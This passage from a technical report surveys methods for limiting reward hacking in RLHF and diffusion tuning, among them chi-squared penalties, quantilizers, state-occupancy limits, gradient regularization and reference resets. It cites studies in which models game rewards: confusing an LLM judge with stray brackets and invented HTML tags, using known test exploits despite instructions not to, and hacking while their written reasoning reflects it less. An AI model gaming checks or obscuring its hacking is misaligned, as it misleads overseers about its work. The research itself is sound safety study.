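The last term is the same for every tuned model, so maximizing the proxy reward minus the chi-squared penalty also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where models are trained on a fixed dataset, use the term pessimism for this principle of choosing the option that looks best under the least favourable interpretation of the data.

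### Covering one model or all of them

Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, the trained model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\dagger}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training chooses from, and $V$ limits the rewards those models can imply. The comparison model $\pi^\dagger$ can be any model we want to match. The bound includes the coverage of $\pi^\dagger$ but of no other model, so theorists call it a single-policy guarantee. Guarantees for DPO, such as the one from Song and colleagues, depend instead on the coverage of the worst-covered model in $\Pi$ (all-policy coverage).

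In an example adapted from the paper, there are 1,000 comparisons. An ordinary response with true reward 0.5 makes up half of the reference model's output, and two rare responses have a probability of 0.0005 each. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. About 14% of such datasets contain neither rare response, and the fit may then assign the higher reward to the wrong one. At $\beta = 0.03$, DPO's target gives that response almost all the probability, so the average true reward is close to zero. χPO's target gives it about 1% and the ordinary response the rest. The ordinary response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so χPO's guarantee for it is strong.

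At $\beta = 0.15$, DPO would have given the ordinary response 94% probability, so a careful choice of $\beta$ nearly fixes the problem in this example. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no choice of $\beta$ fixes it, and DPO with an added likelihood loss also fails.

The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the ideal solution. It also assumes that every candidate model's implied rewards, and hence its density ratios, stay within bounds on all responses. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because clipping the rated pairs doesn't stop the density ratio of an unrated response from growing.

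The best $\beta$ depends on the comparison model's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. With a default setting, the error grows with $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$.

At $R = 4$, the factor $e^{2R}$ is about 3,000, and because the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, offsetting it takes about nine million times as many comparisons. The difficulty comes from Bradley-Terry data and affects earlier guarantees too. A response whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98.2% of its comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%, so it is hard to estimate the size of a large gap from wins and losses.

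Single-policy guarantees are impossible if preferences can form cycles. In this setting, Huang and colleagues look for the model with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. They construct two cases in which one such model has density ratios of at most 2, yet every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount in at least one case, no matter how many comparisons it gets. Establishing that a model is hard to beat requires information about how its rivals perform, including rivals that the data don't cover.

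### Chi-squared tuning on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the summaries against a fixed baseline. These are the win rates, with standard errors over three runs:

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
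| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, and there the two methods perform about the same. χPO degrades far less when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. That matters to a developer who can't measure true quality during training, but the experiment doesn't show that χPO produces a better model than a well-tuned DPO run. At the same $\beta$, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so part of its robustness may come simply from changing the model less.

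*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B over four passes through the training data. DPO's win rate against the untuned model fell well below 50% by the second pass. The paper's method, SquaredPO, held up better than χPO, so there are probably better functions of the ratio than chi-squared.

### Quantilizers and hard caps

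A quantilizer forbids large density ratios, whereas a chi-squared penalty only discourages them. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposed the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

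For a language model, this means sampling from the reference model's best responses by proxy reward. Those responses all get a density ratio of $1/q$, and the others get zero, apart from a possible tie at the boundary. Now let $c(y) \ge 0$ be any cost that the proxy leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the reference model's expected cost, even for a cost nobody has thought of. The proof uses only the cap of $1/q$ on the density ratio, so it also covers best-of-$n$, with $n$ in place of $1/q$, and the ideal model in RDRO, whose ratio has its own cap. The cap is also necessary, because if a single response had a ratio above $1/q$, a cost that fell only on that response would break the bound. Among all models that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest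 average proxy reward, because it gives the responses with the highest proxy reward as much probability as the cap allows.

A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, from the base model, but a KL limit of 2.3 is weaker than the quantilizer's cap of 10 on the density ratio. In the earlier example, a predictor of a trusted assistant gave file deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL limit would let a tuned model delete the files 43% of the time, whereas the cap would limit it to 1%.

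In the toy case, a 0.1-quantilizer gives C 90% of the time and D 10%, for an average true reward of 1.8, which is higher than with either penalty. This is partly luck, since C and D together make up exactly a tenth of the reference model's responses. At $q = 0.02$ the proxy reward rises from 2.2 to 3, but the true reward drops to 1.0, and at $q = 0.01$ the model always answers D. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general criticism that lowering $q$ appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning, and that it is unclear how to choose a safe value.

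The cost bound is useless if the reference model's expected cost is high. If 20% of its responses contain a harmful error, a cap of 10 bounds the tuned model's rate at 200%, which rules nothing out. Rare disasters can also make the expected cost high. If one response in a million does a billion dollars of damage, the reference model's expected cost is \$1,000 per response, and the quantilizer's bound is \$10,000. A cap also doesn't help with errors on common responses. If the proxy overrated A instead of D, tuning could give A all the probability at a ratio of only 1.7.

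Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Ten successive choices, each with its density ratio capped at 10, allow a ratio of ten billion for the whole sequence.

### States visited and action probabilities

The same compounding affects any limit that applies separately to each action. Suppose a controller for an insulin pump chooses between a normal and a slightly low dose. The base controller picks the low dose half the time and the tuned controller picks it 70% of the time, so no single choice has a ratio above 1.4. But over 100 doses, the tuned controller has a 55% chance of giving at least 70 low doses, while the base controller's chance is about 4 in 100,000. The ratio for that outcome is about 14,000, and it leaves the patient in a condition that the base controller almost never produces.

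Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore limit the states that a tuned system visits. They use the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward under the base policy's occupancy measure, and they say that reward hacking occurs if optimizing it leaves the true reward below the base policy's. With $\Delta$ for the gain over the base policy and $\sigma$ for standard deviations under it, they prove

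$$\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat r}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ omits the factor of one half. A stronger correlation calls for a weaker penalty. They also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities can give a guarantee of this kind in general.

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are the same, so the bound applies to the toy case, where the correlation is 0.84. For the χPO target at $\beta = 0.5$, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.30, and the actual gain is 0.42. For the KL target at the same $\beta$, the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than about 0.16, and it falls by almost exactly that much.

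Laidlaw and colleagues tested the limits in five environments. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an unrestricted policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method:

| Environment | Base policy | No limit | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | States and actions, KL | States and actions, chi-squared |
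|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Limits on states made the largest practical difference in glucose control, where limits on actions did not improve on the base policy. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In RLHF the gap between them was 0.13, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Choosing the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which developers don't have. However, chi-squared did well over a wider range of strengths than KL.

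Limiting the density ratio over states usually requires estimating it, because the probability of reaching a state is usually hard to compute, while the probability of a response is easy. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two policies' states apart. Their method is therefore subject to the errors of density-ratio estimation, which are worst when the policies are very different. They expect the distinction to matter more for language models that act as agents over many turns.

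### Pessimistic selection at inference time

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues draw $N$ responses from the reference model and use their scores to find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

average 1. Rejection sampling with these weights then picks the response. In the toy case at $\beta = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the weights are 0, 1.9, 3.9 and 7.9. The procedure accepts about one draw in 8, compared with one in 79 for exact sampling from the KL target.

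In best-of-$N$, a larger $N$ finds more good responses but also more that the reward model overrates. Pessimistic selection sets the caution separately with $\beta$ and uses $N$ only to set the amount of computation, so for a fixed $\beta$ its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. With rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall from a comparison model with coverage $C$ is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can improve on this bound in general. Best-of-$N$ with the ideal $N$ only guarantees a shortfall of at most $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.10.

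The experiments show a smaller difference. This is the percentage lift in GSM8K accuracy over Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, with up to 8,192 responses per problem:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ but kept $N$ fixed at a large value. They point out that answers here are either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen $N$ is nearly optimal in that case.

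*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win rate against the reference model, and the reward model's error by how often it misjudges which of two reference responses is better. By these measures, best-of-$N$ with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and chi-squared selection can be arbitrarily worse than the method the paper proposes. The proposed method draws $N$ responses and returns a random one from the top $1/M$, which makes it a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$, and drawing more samples does not make it perform worse.

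Win rate is a sensible measure of ordinary quality because it matches how people compare chatbots. It is less useful for judging safety, because a disastrous response and a slightly dull one both count as one loss. A method can therefore be optimal for win rate and still have terrible average quality.

### What each limit costs

Sriraman and Block's analysis also gives a price for a cap of $M$. Compared with a model whose ratios are $w^\dagger$, a capped model may lose up to

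$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\max(0,\; w^\dagger - M)\big]$$

in win rate, which is the share of the better model's probability that lies above the cap. In the toy case, the best model always answers C, at a ratio of 11.1. A cap of 10 puts 10% of its probability out of reach, and that is the 10% that the 0.1-quantilizer spends on D.

The price is much higher when good responses are rare. Suppose that a checker marks answers 1 or 0, and that the reference model passes 10%, 1% or 0.01% of the time. The ideal models then pass at these rates:

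| Limit | Largest possible ratio | From 10% | From 1% | From 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | 22,000 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 69% |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 11 | 72% | 8.7% | 0.09% |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

With a reliable checker, the models in the last three rows miss nearly all of the possible improvement on hard problems. If the checker has a flaw that one response in 10,000 exploits, the last column shows how often each model would exploit it, and the limits in the same three rows look like good protection. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell the two situations apart. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. That seems right for hard problems with reliable checkers, but less so for chat, where good responses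 are common and best-of-$n$ already works well under a cap.

Developers can recover some of the lost improvement by tuning in rounds. With a cap of 10 in each round, a response can be up to 100 times as likely after two rounds as it was at the start. If judges rate fresh samples between the rounds, they may see that response up to ten times as often as they would have at the start, before the second round can raise its probability further.

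## Do models that stay closer to the base model hack less?

Developers limit the density ratio hoping that a model that stays closer to the base model will hack its reward less. In experiments it often does, but it has usually also learned less of the intended behavior. Among models that have reached the same reward, the reduction in hacking from staying close is smaller and less reliable. A model that stays close may also still hack if the base model learned to do so from its training text.

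"Closer to the base model" can mean a small divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, which a KL penalty enforces. It can also mean that training keeps some ordinary next-token prediction alongside the reward, or that it drops reward maximization and instead raises the likelihood of selected or labelled text. A model can be close in one sense and far in another. For example, fine-tuning on a few hundred unusual texts uses only a likelihood loss but can move a model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning does.

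In the toy case, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 cuts the probability of the overrated response D from 21% to 5%, but it also lowers the average true reward from 0.82 to 0.70. To show that a penalty does more than slow training, an experiment has to compare hacking at equal performance, or compare the best true performance that each method reaches. Gao and colleagues made such a comparison and found that the penalty worked like early stopping.

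### Tuned penalties and gradient regularization

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared KL penalties with a method that doesn't restrict the distance from the reference model. They suggest that hacking often means climbing a sharp peak in the proxy reward. If a few stray brackets raise an answer's score a lot, the score is probably wrong, because two nearly identical answers should have similar quality.

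They turn this into an inequality. Suppose that the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than $\ell$. Suppose also that a share $P$ of the response pairs a model writes are similar and yet have proxy rewards more than $K$ apart, where $K$ is larger than $\ell$. Then the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss on the model's responses exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell)\big)^2 P.$$

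With $K = 2$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $P = 0.3$, the excess is at least 0.04. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

Gradient regularization steers training away from sharp peaks by maximizing

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Around a flat maximum the gradient stays small even if the parameters shift a little. To estimate the effect of the extra term, the program moves the parameters a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again and divides the difference by the step size. In one set of mathematics runs this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

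The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, so it doesn't strictly cover text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives no protection against a proxy reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

They first tested the method on general instructions with Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the final answers. The researchers searched for the best strength of each method and stopped runs early according to the win rate during training. These are the win rates against reference answers:

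| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

These results favor the KL penalty more than Gao's experiments did. If the penalty only worked as early stopping, unpenalized runs that stopped early should have done about as well, and they didn't. But the best models came from the method that doesn't penalize divergence from the base model.

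The second test used GSM8K, where true performance is the share of correct answers. In one version, a rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
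| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, models learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model ended far below its starting accuracy. The KL penalty prevented that collapse. With the rule, which is much harder to fool, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and didn't help the larger one. So staying close to the base model helped more when the reward was easier to exploit, as the density-ratio theory predicts.

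### Resetting the reference model

A developer can keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current model. In theory, these resets only weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues, like Matrenok and colleagues, show that $N$ rounds with penalty coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/N$.

In practice they did much better than a weaker penalty on Reddit summaries, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge:

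| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties on Pythia 1B, and none matched the gold score achieved with resets. This compares best true performance, so less optimization can't explain the difference.

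The theorem still holds, but it describes the optimum of each round, which a network in training doesn't reach. Ackermann and colleagues think the path training takes matters. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew after each reset while the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, both the gradient and the proxy's error on the model's current responses shrank. The next round therefore began in a region where the proxy was more accurate. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the gradient and the error fell together. Training with resets also takes many more gradient steps.

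Resets gave the larger Qwen model no gain on summaries, and on general instructions they beat a fixed penalty only at the smallest model size. Resetting the reference model in DPO also made little difference, which Ackermann and colleagues suggest is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. But where resets worked, they weakened the constraint keeping the model close to the original, and true performance went up.

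### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

A uniform penalty treats deserved and undeserved high scores alike. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to tell them apart in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They estimate how suspicious each image is by taking the share of the batch it outscores on the proxy reward and subtracting the average share it outscores on two other reward models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 10% and 20% on the others gets $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$.

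GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of them. It resets the reference model when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. It also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

In separate runs, He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render written words correctly and to place the right objects in a scene. HPSv3 in the table is a model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

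| Task | Training | Score on the trained task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Untuned model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Words | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Words | Uniform KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Words | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| Objects | Untuned model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects | Uniform KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
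| Objects | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The uniform penalty preserved image quality, but those models also learned less of the task, so comparing them with the unpenalized runs doesn't show whether the penalty reduced hacking or only limited learning. GARDO matched the unpenalized score and lost much less quality, which is better evidence that a penalty can reduce hacking. Some of GARDO's quality advantage came from its diversity bonus, but without the bonus the HPSv3 score on the object task was still 8.61, well above 6.91.

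GARDO didn't eliminate reward hacking. On the object task, the tuned model ended with a lower HPSv3 score than the untuned model. If we take HPSv3 as the true reward, this counts as hacking under the definition that He and colleagues adopt. The method also needs reward models that don't share the proxy's flaws. The paper presents ImageReward and an aesthetic score as unseen measures, but GARDO uses both models to find suspicious images, so HPSv3 is the fairer test.

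In a separate counting experiment, a strict penalty limited how much models improved with tuning. Models were trained on scenes with one to nine objects, then asked to draw ten. The untuned model succeeded 1% of the time. Tuned models succeeded 28% of the time with no penalty, 27% with a uniform penalty at $\beta = 0.01$, 9% with a uniform penalty at $\beta = 0.04$, and 38% with GARDO.

Other results on image models conflict on whether uniform penalties reduce hacking. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, report that runs with and without a KL penalty had similar defects once they reached comparable rewards, so the penalty mainly changed how long hacking took to appear. Training on two rewards at once reduced and delayed hacking, but the shortcuts returned with long enough training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward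 Distillation* (2026) found that an adaptive KL penalty reduced one common shortcut, plain white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high. In both papers, the evidence comes largely from looking at images.

The second paper also lists scores for an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, trained on a single preference model. Its score on that model rose from 22.34 to 23.31 with a KL penalty and to 23.41 without one. At these nearly equal rewards, the penalized version scored slightly higher on ImageReward (1.28 against 1.24) but slightly lower on aesthetics (5.92 against 6.15), so neither version was clearly better.

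*iADD* (2026) compares diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. Here a KL penalty did make the model more resistant to hacking, but it performed worse than the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty.

### Coding and mathematics with a checker

Developers have been less likely to keep the penalty when a program checks the answers. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the GLM-4.5 and OLMo teams dropped it for such tasks, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. Those choices are little evidence of whether the penalty reduces hacking, because testing that requires an environment where researchers know what the cheats are.

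In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on hard programming problems in which three known exploits could make the tests pass. They described the exploits in the prompt and instructed the model not to use them. They tried KL penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to hack in most settings.

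This is unsurprising given the closed-form solution. At $\beta = 0.02$, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, under the ideal policy. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, that is enough to make an exploit nearly certain even if the reference model would use it only once in a billion responses. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but penalties of this size leave a lot of room for hacking. The experiment shows that common settings don't prevent hacking, but not whether a penalty strong enough to prevent it would still let the model learn.

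In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI varied only the penalty and found that models learned to hack with or without it. The penalized models' written reasoning reflected the hacking less often.

Hacking may depend more on which probabilities stay close to the base model's than on how close the model stays overall. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's next-token predictions on the prompt, not to those on the response. Across three tasks, hack rates stayed under 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. True accuracy was equal or better, so the lower hack rates did not come with less learning.

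This method does not limit the density ratio discussed in this report, which is over responses. According to the paper, models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task. If so, a model could write very different responses from the reference model and still avoid hacking, because it would still represent the task in the same way.

### Keeping a likelihood loss in the mix

InstructGPT used a mixed loss as early as 2022. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning by adding one more term to the RLHF objective:

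$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

Ouyang and colleagues added a pretraining term to the loss because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The term reversed most of this decline, and raising the KL penalty instead worked less well. This is evidence that the term reduces forgetting, but they didn't test whether it made the model exploit its reward model less.

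There is no strong reason to expect the pretraining term to reduce hacking. The pretraining text doesn't contain responses to the prompts that the reward model scores, so a model that could set its probabilities separately for each prompt could optimize the pretraining term perfectly and hack just as much as before. Any protection has to come from shared parameters, which let training on ordinary text also affect the model's answers to rated prompts.

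A likelihood loss on responses to the rated prompts has a more direct effect. For one prompt, suppose that we maximize the average reward plus $\lambda$ times the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own responses. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w(y) = \frac{\lambda}{\nu - r(y)},$$

where $\nu$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the toy case at $\lambda = 1$, D still rises to 71%, but A keeps a quarter of its original probability. Under the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, where D reaches 79%, A keeps only about 3% of its original probability.

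So this loss preserves what the model already did but does little to stop a rare response from becoming more likely. At $\lambda = 2.8$, D gets 21% of the probability, as it does under the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, but the average true reward is 0.50 instead of 0.82 because much of the remaining probability stays on A, a common but worthless response.

*Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025) uses this kind of loss for image and video generation. It penalizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence averaged over a fixed dataset, which is equivalent to maximizing the data's likelihood. The paper attributes hacking in earlier methods to unreliable penalties, with symptoms including lower quality, exaggerated style and reduced diversity. A loss that preserves old behaviour is particularly suited to preventing reduced diversity. According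 to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the developers tested the method with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, but the scale of the testing doesn't settle whether hacking would differ at equal true performance.

### DPO with a supervised loss

The same idea appears in DPO, where developers often add a supervised loss on the chosen responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that this isn't just a practical fix. They start from a cautious objective, which looks for the model that does best under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons:

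$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}(r) \Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is a baseline, such as the distribution of chosen responses, $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\eta$ is its weight. Now swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward $r$, the best model is the exponentially reweighted one, with density ratio $w_r$, and the reward and penalty terms for $\pi$ come to $\beta \log Z$. The baseline's average reward is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\log w_r] + \beta \log Z$. The normalizers cancel, and what remains to be minimized is

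$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\log w_r] + \eta\,\mathcal{L}(r).$$

The first term is a supervised loss on the baseline's responses, and the second is the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the result resists overoptimization as long as the data cover a good model, even if they don't cover every bad one.

The proof's weak point is the swap, which is valid if the set of candidate rewards is convex, so that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Huang and colleagues, who proposed chi-squared preference optimization, object that language models don't meet this condition. Averaging the implicit rewards of two models gives the reward of a third, whose probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the first two. A network that can represent the first two models may be unable to represent the third. They give a counterexample in which DPO with an added likelihood loss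 fails, so the gap in the proof matters at least in principle.

The loss can still help in simple cases. If judges again compare only A and B in the toy case, DPO alone could leave 90% of the probability on D, for an average true reward of 0.06. Adding any amount of supervised loss on the chosen responses raises the average true reward to between 0.58 and 0.73, because it removes all probability from D, which is never chosen. But it also removes all probability from C, the best response, for the same reason.

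Liu and colleagues found that adding the supervised loss slowed the fall in the chosen responses' probability and improved scores on chat benchmarks, but neither result directly measures hacking. The added loss keeps the model near the chosen responses in the dataset, so the quality of those responses limits how much it helps.

### Training by likelihood on labelled text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used automatic scorers to rate text for toxicity, personal information or badly formatted code, and compared several ways to use the scores during pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece of text and trains on all of it with the usual next-token loss. Users then prompt the trained model with the "good" marker.

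This method reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving the model's general abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The models were small. The researchers measured success with the same automatic scorers that had labelled the training text, so the experiment can't show whether the models exploited mistakes in the scores.

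The target of conditional training limits such exploitation. It is the distribution of text given a good label, so no density ratio can exceed one divided by the share of text labelled good, as with DDRO. In the toy case, if a scorer labels B, C and D as good, they make up 40% of the reference model's responses, so the largest ratio is 2.5. The target gives B 75%, C 22.5% and D 2.5%, for an average true reward of 1.2. The scorer is wrong about D, but the size of D's inflated score no longer affects D's probability under the target.

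In later work, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025, *Safety Pretraining*) combined conditional labels on harmful text with filtering, rewritten data and examples of refusals. The success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% without a loss on general tasks. This drop is the result of all four methods together, and it measures resistance to harmful requests rather than reward hacking.

Likelihood training can also help repair a model that has already learned to hack. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to pick the hacking model's response out of a group whose other responses all come from the base model. As in ordinary density-ratio estimation, the network's scores recover the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. They then split this score into features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of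 hacking. One of their four remedies samples new responses, selects those that score well for legitimate reasons and trains on them by likelihood. Across the four remedies, they report less hacking and capabilities within 3% of the original model's.

### Likelihood training can move a model further

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning kept models closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning did. At the same performance on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of their earlier abilities. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the base model and the tuned model on the new task.

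The explanation is that many different models can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends towards one near the starting point because it strengthens successful responses the model already gives. Supervised training moves the model towards its data, however far that is from the starting point. The distance mattered more than the type of loss. When the researchers constructed supervised data to keep the divergence as small as possible, supervised tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

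Forgetting and hacking are different problems, though, and a method that forgets less can hack more. If B and C are correct in the toy case and a flawed checker also accepts D, reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ approaches the reference model conditioned on passing, which outputs D 2.5% of the time at a divergence of 0.92. Supervised tuning on a dataset that contains only C would move further, to a divergence of 2.4, but it would never output D, because someone chose the data carefully.

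### When the starting model has learned to cheat

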